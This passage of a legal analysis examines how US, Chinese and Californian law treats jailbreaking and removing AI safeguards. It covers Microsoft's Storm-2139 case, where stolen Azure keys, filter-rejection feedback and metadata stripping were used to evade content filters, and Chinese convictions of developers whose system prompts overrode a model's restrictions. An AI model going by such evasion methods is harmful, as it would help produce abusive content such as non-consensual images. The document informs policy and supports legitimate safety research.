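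This reading would also make a lot of ordinary behaviour a federal offence. If a filter wrongly blocks a biology teacher's question and the teacher rephrases it until the model answers, the teacher has got past the same barrier as the person asking about weapons. Prosecutors would probably not charge the teacher, but a court might hesitate to adopt a rule that relied on prosecutors not to bring such cases.

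There is a good technical argument that the Act does cover jailbreaks, because they resemble an attack called SQL injection. Many websites have a search box that passes whatever a visitor types to a database. In SQL injection, the visitor types a command instead of a search term, and the database returns private records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers such attacks illegal under the Act, even though anyone can use the search box. Jailbreaks also use an open text box to bypass software's limits. The comparison is imperfect because SQL injection usually retrieves stored records, whereas a jailbreak usually doesn't.

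An article in Lawfare goes further than Albert and colleagues, arguing that manipulating an AI system can be a computer crime, though it accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research. Its strongest example is a prompt that produces ready-to-run malicious code. Such code is dangerous, but liability under the Act depends on whether the person had permission to access the computer, not on how dangerous the answer was.

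Companies sometimes have an incentive to describe jailbreaking as hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a federal court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The newspaper was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and had used the prompts to gather evidence.

Publishing a jailbreak probably carries less legal risk than using one. In 2008 Boston's transit authority tried to stop students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from giving a talk about how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk would transmit information that could damage its computers. The judge doubted that speaking to an audience counted as a transmission under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the case settled before the court issued a written opinion. Albert and colleagues think a defendant could make a similar free-speech argument about jailbreaks written in plain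 English. A court might reply that a prompt works like a command and commands get less protection.

A customer's legal position gets worse once the provider closes the account. In 2024 a federal court in California held that a company can't withdraw permission to use its public website just by sending unwanted visitors a letter, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024). The company had not put up a technical barrier. Blocking a login is such a barrier, so someone who returns under a false name is easier to accuse of unauthorized access than someone whose account still works.

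### Stolen keys and downloaded models

Using a stolen API key is the clearest violation. The thief had no permission to use the model at all, so there is no need to ask whether a refusal marks off a separate area.

Good intentions don't protect researchers from liability. A researcher who finds a leaked key and uses it to test a model's safeguards has still intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Albert and colleagues say that such researchers avoid liability only if they got authorization first.

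A reseller's customers are harder to convict than the reseller. The Act requires intentional access without authorization, so a customer who reasonably believed the reseller was legitimate would have a defence. A jury would be less likely to believe that defence from someone who paid in cryptocurrency for "no guardrails" at a fraction of the normal price.

Someone who modifies a downloaded model has no access barrier left to get past. Renting a computer for the work doesn't change much, because the modifier has permission to use the machine, and after *Van Buren*, breaking the provider's rules about what to run on it is no longer enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

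The Act can still apply to what someone does with the altered model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* distinguishes between using a model and using its output to hack another site, which may itself be a crime. An attacker who uses an altered model to break into a hospital's computers faces the same charge as one who wrote the code by hand. This gives attackers some reason to fear prosecution, but not the person who altered and posted the model. Stealing a provider's unpublished weights would also be a straightforward offence, since the thief would have to get into the provider's computers.

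### Digital locks and section 1201

Section 1201 has two rules that could matter for AI. The first forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The second forbids trafficking in tools or services made primarily for that purpose, so unlike the hacking statute, it can apply to a supplier who never accesses the provider's computers.

A measure controls access if people normally need to supply something, with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work. A password on software and the encryption on a film both do this. A model's refusal doesn't, because the customer is already using the software and the refusal affects only what it produces. The forbidden answer isn't a locked copyrighted work either, because it doesn't exist until the model writes it.

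Anti-circumvention law fits refusals in an open-weight model even less well, because the weights are public and no lock controls access to them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. A provider that distributed its weights in encrypted form would have a better claim against someone who broke the encryption, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

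The US Copyright Office considered jailbreaks in 2024. Every three years it reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201, and AI researchers had asked for one to cover studies of bias, harmful output and other problems of trustworthiness. The Librarian of Congress, who has the final say, refused. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose account comes from people involved in the effort to protect researchers, nevertheless considers the reasoning good news. The Office concluded that several common research techniques don't violate section 1201 in the first place:

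- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after the provider has suspended or banned the old one
- getting round limits on how many requests a user can make in a given time

The Office gave researchers an interpretation instead of an exemption. An exemption would have bound the courts for three years, whereas a judge who finds the interpretation unconvincing can reject it. The interpretation also covers only those techniques, so a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias may still be violating the law. A separate exemption for security research doesn't clearly cover work on discrimination, inaccuracy or fabricated sexual images.

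The Office's reasoning also helps people who aren't researchers. Whether a jailbreak circumvents an access control doesn't depend on who wrote it, so if a professor's jailbreak is outside section 1201, a criminal reseller's is too. The ban on tools also wouldn't reach someone who sells only jailbreak prompts. Only sellers who also supply a way past the login remain exposed to liability.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

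Microsoft invoked both laws, along with many other legal claims, in its lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, the company discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make images it prohibits. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In February 2025 it identified four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The allegations come mainly from Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) and remain unproven.

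Creators in the group allegedly wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels. Users then made the images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft counts thousands of harmful images in all. Three people it traced to Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

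The keys belonged to several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint does not establish exactly how the group got all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes members collecting credentials that customers had accidentally made public.

The software let users type requests into a simple screen instead of writing code, and a relay server passed the requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. When Microsoft's filter rejected a request, the software reported the rejection. Microsoft believes these reports helped the group learn how to get past the filter. The software could also replace the hidden data that marked an image as AI-made. The group was therefore accused of misusing access, evading filters and removing labels.

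Microsoft made seven claims:

| Claim | What the defendants allegedly did | Money Microsoft could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entered Microsoft's computers with stolen keys, causing damage and loss | Compensation and punitive damages |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Got past the key system and the content filters | Actual damages, or $200 to $2,500 per act |
| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplied tools and services for getting past them | Actual damages, or $200 to $2,500 per act |
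| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Made images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | Actual damages |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Ran an enterprise based on repeated fraud | Triple damages and legal fees |
| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | Used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission | Compensation and punitive damages |
| Tortious interference, under Virginia law | Used up money in customers' accounts, disrupting their contracts | Actual damages |

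The hacking claim is strong on access, because the service is open only to customers who log in. Microsoft's losses are also easy to show, since its staff and lawyers spent months investigating and it says the group used more than $5,000 worth of services without paying. The complaint is vaguer about damage, which this part of the Act also requires. Making an image doesn't stop the service from working for anyone else. If a judge found no damage, Microsoft could still rely on the Act's main offence, which doesn't require it.

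Microsoft has a good argument under section 1201 about its API keys and a doubtful one about its content filters. An API key is a fairly ordinary digital lock, and Microsoft argues that the software behind it is a copyrighted work. It also argues that getting past its content filters was circumvention, but only months earlier the Copyright Office had taken the view that jailbreak prompts are not circumvention. Microsoft could answer that this group used custom software and stolen keys, not just cleverly worded prompts.

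The trademark claim is the oddest, because Microsoft's own service added the hidden label to each image and the label was accurate about where the image came from. Microsoft argues that the label would lead people to wrongly assume the company was connected with the content or approved of it.

The case against the Hong Kong defendant shows why Microsoft brought so many claims. The complaint links that person to a version of the software built for Google's cloud service, with keys apparently stolen from Google's customers. Microsoft did not accuse the person of entering its own computers, so it relied on the trafficking and racketeering claims, which can cover people who supply or organise an operation.

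Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. At the statutory rates, the penalties would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million, excluding any other claims. It is unclear whether Microsoft could collect the money from individuals in Iran or Vietnam.

The group's website could be seized without finding anyone's assets, because an American court can give orders to the companies that run the internet's .org and .net addresses even if the defendants ignore the court. To justify suing in Virginia, Microsoft pointed out that those companies are based there and that one of the group's servers was there too. In January 2025 Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reported that a judge had authorised the seizure of a website that Microsoft considered essential to the scheme.

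The seizure and the unsealed court papers alarmed the group. On channels that Microsoft was watching, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, offering information about other members. One email claimed that a rival's service had over 3,500 users and might be stealing millions of dollars' worth of access, but the sender was apparently trying to shift blame, so the claim is not reliable.

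Microsoft described the result as a "powerful deterrent impact". The messages show that members feared exposure, and a fine they would never pay might not have frightened them as much. The messages don't show that anyone gave up the trade. Microsoft had also cut off much of the known access by replacing the stolen keys around September 2024, three months before it sued.

There have been few other public developments in the case. In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer members to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reported that the company had also identified one member in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld their names. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the Illinois member to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to refile them.

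Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure of Storm-2139's domains but no judgment, damages or arrests. It does record arrests in some other cases. In November 2024, for example, Microsoft seized websites that sold tools for stealing logins, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group behind them to two to three years in prison. Storm-2139's members may still be prosecuted, but so far they seem mainly to have lost a website, the keys they stole and, in some cases, their anonymity.

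### Prison sentences in China

Chinese courts have sent people to prison for bypassing a model's safeguards, although the charge concerned the model's output. The best-known case involves Alien Chat, an app that offered emotional companionship from AI characters. Its two developers launched it in Shanghai in 2023, using a language model from abroad without the security assessment and registration that China requires. According to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they wrote system prompts (standing instructions that an app gives a model before each conversation) to override the model's restrictions on obscene content. They also used popularity rankings and rewards to spread the app.

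Police detained the pair in April 2024. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). ComplexDiscovery puts the membership fees at more than 3.63 million yuan, or about $520,000.

Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The share may have been different among users who didn't pay. The Xuhui District People's Court still found the sample sufficient and convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit in September 2025. Cao (2026) reports sentences of four years for one and 18 months for the other, and OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026) adds that the court imposed fines.

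Both developers appealed. In January 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing to get expert opinions on technical questions, and neither court appears to have announced a result since. Those opinions could matter a great deal, because if the foreign model would have written much the same material without the developers' instructions, the developers would seem less responsible. If it would have refused without them, the instructions are strong evidence that the developers intended the result.

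More convictions followed. OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) describes people convicted of selling AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026) covers a case in Zhejiang province, where a former game programmer and his team modified a model to bypass its safety controls and generated hundreds of thousands of images. Both are short AI-written summaries, so their details may be unreliable.

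These prosecutions avoided most of the problems that arise under American law. Nobody had to decide whether using a system prompt counted as hacking or a refusal counted as a digital lock. The prosecutors in the Alien Chat case also had defendants within their jurisdiction, the company's customer records, and chats they could read.

This approach works only where the output is itself illegal. Many countries allow adults to write and read erotic fiction, so a companion app like Alien Chat might not break any criminal law there. Prosecutors also cannot use this approach against someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the modified model without producing anything illegal.

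### Room for good-faith research

A broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would put people who attack models to make them safer at legal risk. The Act has no exemption for research and contains close to a dozen separate grounds for liability, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). *Van Buren* protects a researcher who tests a service from an ordinary account and breaks only its terms of service. It doesn't settle whether the researcher is liable for getting past a safety filter, which is usually the purpose of the test.

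The risk of prosecution fell in 2022, when the Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Act. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change this policy at any time. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and many AI studies fall outside it because testing whether a model produces racist text, for example, isn't necessarily security work.

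Legal threats can discourage research even if the claims behind them would fail in court. A university lab with no legal budget may drop a project after one threatening letter. Albert and colleagues cite an online archive of companies' legal threats against security researchers, going back decades.

In 2024, a group of 23 AI experts proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would voluntarily promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers. More than 350 other people signed an open letter calling for similar protection. Albert and colleagues support such promises but also want Congress to narrow the Act, because a company can withdraw a promise when the research becomes embarrassing.

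Government agencies have been sympathetic but have provided little protection. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of specific protections for AI research, but the proposed exemption failed. The department was also considering whether to extend its charging policy to people who report flaws in AI systems. In August 2025 EFF still considered the Act vague and in need of reform, despite helpful court rulings and changes in federal policy. The next round of copyright exemptions is due in 2027.

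One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A statute could reduce this risk by protecting only conduct that a court can check, such as reporting the flaw promptly and not selling access to it. Storm-2139's providers would have failed both conditions. But a duty to report works only if the AI company has a proper channel for reports, and most still lack one.

A safe harbour in the federal hacking statute would still leave researchers exposed to other claims. California has its own computer-crime law, which requires much the same proof. Since *Van Buren*, companies have also turned to claims of trespass and breach of contract. A researcher who has agreed not to get round a model's safeguards can breach that agreement without hacking anything.

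## Licences and terms of use

Providers rely heavily on licences and terms of use because someone can break a promise not to tamper without hacking anything. They can write almost any rules into these documents, but enforcing them in court is harder, especially against someone who has altered a downloaded model.

### What the terms forbid, and what happens to people who break them

OpenAI's rules are fairly typical of a hosted service. In January 2025 its usage policies required customers to obey the law and forbade them to harm anyone, develop weapons or impersonate people without consent. The policies also barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. OpenAI's 2023 terms banned using the model's output to develop competing models. Henderson and Lemley collect these terms, and those of other companies, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence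 Terms of Use Restrictions*.

Terms of use often restrict more than the safeguards block. Models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice even where the provider's terms restricted it, so a customer could break the terms without bypassing a safeguard.

Meta's September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 is unusually direct about tampering for an open-weight licence. It forbids intentionally removing safety measures, helping anyone else to do so, or enabling functions that Meta has disabled. A biology teacher who edits out needless refusals would be in breach. The MIT licence on GLM-5.3 Flash has no such rule, so contract law does not deter tampering with that model. Anyone put off by Meta's terms can start from a model with looser ones.

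Companies that host AI models usually punish misuse by closing the user's account. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a "clone" of US presidential candidate Dean Phillips that could talk to voters. Midjourney, an image service, went further in its terms, warning people who cost it money by infringing copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It removed the passage after researchers objected.

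Meta cannot enforce its terms by closing accounts when people run Llama on their own machines. In March 2023 it sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no provider that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over these terms. Obvious defendants included people who had used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make intimate images of others without consent, which its licence almost certainly forbids. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered models to make such images, but under California's unfair-competition law. None of the seven claims in Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 is for breach of Microsoft's terms either.

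### There may be nothing to license

A software licence normally gets its force from copyright. Copying the program without permission is illegal, and the owner grants permission on certain conditions. Someone who breaks a condition closely tied to the copyright loses that permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. This fails if the owner has no copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies hold copyright in the things they most want to control.

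The US Copyright Office requires a work to have a human author. In 2023 it compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, with the machine deciding how to carry them out. Any copyright in a model's output is more likely to belong to a user who added something creative than to the company that trained the model. Most providers disclaim ownership of the output anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign any rights they may have in it to the user.

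Copyright protection for model weights is more contentious. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The weights are also the procedure for turning an input into an output, and American copyright law doesn't protect procedures, however they are written down.

The best argument for copyright in model weights is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, much as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. Their answer seems right, but a court impressed by the cost and skill of training a model might still look for a way to protect it.

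A provider could instead claim copyright in the training data and argue that the model contains it. But providers collected most of that data from other people, and the argument would help the authors who are suing providers for copying. The software that runs the weights is probably protected by copyright, but it is simple and easy to replace.

### Following an altered model through three holders

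Without copyright, the provider has to rely on the contract alone, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a person clicked to accept. They don't enforce terms that are only posted on a website, and they sometimes enforce terms mentioned near the button on a sign-in page. Meta and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, require people to click to accept the terms before downloading models from their official pages. Other people then upload the same models elsewhere, sometimes with the licence changed or missing.

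Suppose a hobbyist accepts a licence like Llama 3.2's, downloads the model, removes its refusals and posts the result without the licence. A start-up finds this copy and sells access to it. A fraudster subscribes and uses it to write scam messages.

The hobbyist agreed to the licence and broke it. If the provider can identify the hobbyist, it has a claim, but it would struggle to prove a loss because it gave the model away. A court could order the hobbyist to take the file down, but other people would still have any copies they had saved.

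A start-up that finds a model a hobbyist has posted in breach of its licence has not itself agreed to the licence. That hardly matters if copyright protects the weights, because copying them without a valid licence is infringement. If copyright doesn't protect them, the provider would need to show something like a joint plan between the start-up and the hobbyist to break the licence, which is difficult if the start-up just came across the file. Courts have occasionally held later owners of a physical object or a piece of software to the terms attached to it, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that there is any property here for the terms to attach to. The provider's position would be better if the hobbyist had kept the licence with the file and the hosting site had made the start-up accept it, but someone who posts a model in breach of its licence has little reason to arrange this.

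The fraudster's only contract is with the start-up, which may prohibit fraud in its own terms but may not care about enforcing them. The people who receive the scam messages have no contract with any of the three.

So the licence loses most of its force at the first upload, which is also when an altered model stops being one person's experiment.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even the hobbyist might have a defence, called preemption. Federal law bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and state law governs contracts. Preemption can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left some things free for everyone to copy and a state could otherwise undo that choice.

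American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract isn't equivalent to copyright, because copyright binds everyone, not just the parties to an agreement. Many courts follow that decision. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use a contract to control copying.

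The social network X sued Bright Data, a company that collected public posts and sold the data. In 2024, a California judge, William Alsup, held that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system" through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of users.

Henderson and Lemley think terms against competition are the most likely to fail under these rulings. A ban on training a rival model with ChatGPT's answers is much like the Genius case, because the company wants to control what people make from text it doesn't own. Such a ban may also conflict with antitrust law. Judges may also have little sympathy for a company that objects to others training on its model's answers after it trained that model on other people's writing and called this fair use.

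Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms have a better chance of surviving preemption, because these terms are mostly about harm. If a group copied ChatGPT's answers into social media posts for a disinformation campaign, OpenAI's complaint would be about the deception and the damage to its own reputation rather than the copying. Judge Alsup accepted that state privacy laws can survive preemption, and a term against impersonating real people has a similar purpose. Henderson and Lemley would like some narrow terms of this kind to be enforceable. A company can, for example, forbid its customers to generate hate speech, which the First Amendment would stop a legislature from banning.

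A ban on removing safeguards is harder to classify. Its purpose is safety, but it forbids altering the weights, and control over adaptations of a work is one of the main rights that copyright gives an owner. A provider with no copyright in the weights would be claiming part of that right by contract. The provider could answer that it lets people adapt the model and objects only to one dangerous kind of change. That is probably the better argument, at least against someone who clicked "accept". It would be weaker if the licence also restricted competitors, since a judge might then suspect that safety was an excuse.

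Providers have their own reasons not to test these terms in court. Websites are adding "do not train" clauses to their terms, and if a provider persuaded a court to enforce its terms against a modifier, a website might soon use that ruling against the provider. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce their competition terms well before their safety terms, because more money is at stake.

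### California's rule on licensees who disable labels

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required large providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. A provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling function. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled this function, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

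These duties were due to start on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed them to 2 August, according to the National Law Review to match the European Union's timetable. SB 1000, a further amendment that took effect immediately, replaced the duty to revoke on 30 September 2026, 59 days after it began. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the two versions.

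| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with over 1 million monthly users | Any provider whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| When granting a licence | Bind the licensee by contract to keep the labelling function | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| On learning that a licensee has disabled labelling | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice |
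| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back |

If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits to doing neither, the provider must report it to California's attorney general. If both the provider and the licensee use all the time allowed, the process can take a week.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), each day a provider is in breach counts as a separate violation, so a provider that knowingly did nothing for 30 days past the deadline could owe $150,000. The daily rule doesn't mention licensees. A licensee who removes the labelling and ignores the notice may therefore owe much less than a provider that failed to send the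 notice, unless the altered system makes the licensee a provider too.

Ending the licensee's authorisation works well for a hosted system, because the provider can switch off the licensee's access. For a model that people can download, it may be weaker than the provider's other option, giving notice. A downloaded file keeps running after the licence ends, and the Act no longer requires a licensee to stop using it after revocation. A notice triggers a legal duty that expressly covers copies and modified versions.

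That duty also comes from the statute, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone owns the weights or that a licence is an enforceable contract. This is closer to what Henderson and Lemley recommended. They described the original scheme as a best-effort approach that gave people little incentive to comply. As late as June, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) described a draft that put the labelling duty in the licence terms.

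The new version doesn't solve the problem of the three holders. The provider has to act only if it knows that an "identifiable" licensee made the change, which may exclude a hobbyist with a pseudonym. The start-up may not be a licensee. Under the Act, providers also need not monitor or investigate, and since the 72 hours begin only when a provider finds out about a change, a cautious company might prefer not to look for changes.

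Hosting sites may matter more. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that they will have their own duties from 1 January 2027. A site can also stop offering a file regardless of who has agreed to which terms. None of these rules covers a model's refusals.

### What terms can still do

Terms of use help most when a company can enforce them without going to court. A provider that hosts its model can point to the published rule a customer broke, which makes closing the account easier to defend and less arbitrary for the customer. Published terms also help with later legal claims, because a person who clicked to accept a ban on tampering will find it hard to argue that they thought the provider allowed it.

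Companies also cite their terms of use to defend themselves. OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT and argued that the newspaper's prompts "blatantly violate" its terms.

For downloaded models, licence terms mainly influence people who want to behave well. A law firm adapting a model will probably keep its safeguards if the licence requires it, because even a lawsuit the firm would win costs money. Henderson and Lemley cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they ought to keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. Machine-learning researchers seem to feel this strongly. Some describe training on the output of a rival's model as "stealing", although the rival probably doesn't own that output.

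The same respect for terms is a problem when it deters people from testing whether a model is safe. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, including against researchers who published unwelcome results. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider two remedies: voiding problematic terms, and penalising companies for the cumulative use of terms they can't enforce. The second would discourage bluffing, but a company might also drop its ban on removing safeguards, because nobody yet knows whether a court would enforce it.

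The safe harbour that AI experts proposed in 2024 would be a simpler fix, and providers could write it into their licences tomorrow.

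## Civil liability for harm after a safeguard is removed

A licence binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't help a stranger who gets hurt. Tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongful injury, doesn't depend on an agreement. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under American law a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

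Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The claim usually fails if the injury was unforeseeable. A related set of rules, product liability, applies to businesses that make or sell products. In practice, American states mix strict rules, under which even a careful manufacturer may have to pay, with rules that resemble negligence, though lawyers often call product liability as a whole strict.

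When someone removes a safeguard and harm follows, a court has to decide how to divide the blame between the company that built the product and whoever altered it. American judges have done this for decades in cases about factory and farm machines, and New York's rulings are especially detailed.

### Machine guards in New York

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a moulding machine closed on his hand in October 1971. The machine's manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulds with a safety gate and fitted interlocks that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the gate made impossible. It cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, so the machine could now run with a hand inside it.

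Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in other machines at the factory. It complained in a letter that Plastic Jewel had "completely flaunted the safeties", but refused to change the design. A jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the claim. The majority judged the machine as it left the manufacturer, when it was safe because an intact gate would have made the accident impossible. Reed-Prentice was not responsible for a later change that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The majority thought a wider duty would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products.

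Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing Reed-Prentice's sale of the machine to giving a loaded gun to a boy. Plastic Jewel could not make its product on the machine without cutting the hole, and Reed-Prentice had sold it the machine anyway, for $28,000. An expert had testified that a control requiring the operator to keep both hands on buttons would have cost $200.

The majority's rule, the substantial modification defence, is still law in New York, but later rulings have narrowed it. In a 1986 case about a forklift with an easily removed overhead guard, the court held that a manufacturer can be liable if it purposely built the product to be usable without the guard.

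A second exception involves warnings. In 1993 Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder at the grocery store where he worked. The grinder had a guard when the store acquired it, but someone later removed it. According to the Second Circuit's *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998), the manufacturer, Hobart, sold the grinder in 1961 without any warning about using it unguarded. After learning that many buyers were removing the guards, Hobart began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962.

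The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked New York's highest court whether Hobart could be liable for failing to warn even if *Robinson* protected it from a claim about the design. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the state court held that it could. The reasons for not requiring a design that nobody can alter are weaker for warnings, or don't apply at all. For example, a label is presumably much cheaper than a tamper-proof grinder.

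The manufacturer may owe little on such a claim. The jury assigned Hobart 5% of the liability and the store 95%. On a partial retrial, another jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano. A claimant who already knew the danger may recover nothing, as *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery* illustrates.

The defence can also fail because the safeguard was badly designed. Jessica Bowers was 16 when a borrowed post-hole digger caught her jacket and severed her arm. The digger's owner, a grape farmer, had thrown away its plastic safety shield after years of contact with the ground had wrecked it. One engineer admitted that the shield sometimes hit the ground in field tests, but the companies never tested how much contact it could withstand.

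In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the Court of Appeals upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million. The jury had assigned 30% of the fault to the farmer and about two-thirds to the companies that designed, made and sold the digger. Judge Smith, the only dissenter, noted that a new shield cost $40 and took half an hour to fit. He thought juries commonly blame whichever defendant has the most money.

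Each case has a rough parallel in AI:

| Case | Why the guard was missing | Closest AI parallel |
|---|---|---|
| *Robinson* | The employer cut a hole in it | A reseller edits the refusals out of a model |
| The 1986 forklift case | It was easy to take off | A provider publishes a filter that users can choose not to run |
| *Liriano* | Someone at the store removed it | A provider knows that fine-tuning weakens refusals but doesn't tell customers |
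| *Hoover* | It broke during use | Refusals weaken when a firm fine-tunes a model on harmless data |

It is unsettled whether an AI model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American courts had most often held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. But the *Robinson* defence also covers negligence, so a provider could try to use it whether or not a model counts as a product.

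The defence suits open-weight models better than hosted ones. A provider gives up control of an open-weight model when it publishes the weights, much as Reed-Prentice gave up control of its machine on delivery. If customers fine-tune the refusals out of a model on the provider's own service, the provider still controls the model.

Warnings would help few of the people harmed by altered models. The label on a meat grinder warns the person whose hand is at risk, but a hacker's victim never sees the model, and the hacker wants the refusals gone. A warning is more useful to a firm that might weaken a model's refusals by accident, or to someone who doesn't know that a chatbot will encourage a dangerous plan.

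### A clinic, a reseller and a model without refusals

Suppose a start-up removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells access to it. A customer uses the model to break into a clinic's computers and locks the staff out of its records. A nurse who can't see a patient's allergy record gives the patient a drug that causes a permanent injury. The patient sues the customer, the start-up and the original provider in a state that follows New York's rules.

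The customer has the weakest defence. Breaking into the clinic was deliberate, and anyone could foresee that patients might suffer if staff lost their records. The customer could argue that the nurse should have asked about allergies, but that would at most shift part of the blame to the clinic. The patient's main difficulty would be finding the customer and collecting damages.

The start-up can't rely on *Robinson*, because the model already lacked its safeguards when the start-up supplied it. The patient would argue that the start-up carelessly removed a protection against this kind of misuse and then sold the model to anyone who paid.

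The start-up could reply that the customer committed the crime. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is for a third party's misuse to excuse a defendant only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A company that advertises a model that never refuses a request would struggle to show that the misuse was unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. The law also differs between states.

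The start-up might do better to argue that it was careful. It could say that security testers need models without refusals, and that it checked who its customers were, monitored their use and cut off anyone who attacked a stranger's network. A jury could accept this if it were true. Negligence law therefore gives resellers a reason to add their own safeguards, which a flat ban on removing refusals would not.

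The claim against the original provider is the hardest. Under *Robinson*, the provider would argue that the model refused such requests when it was supplied, and that the start-up later changed it. The patient could reply, as in *Hoover*, that the refusals were badly designed because they were so easy to remove.

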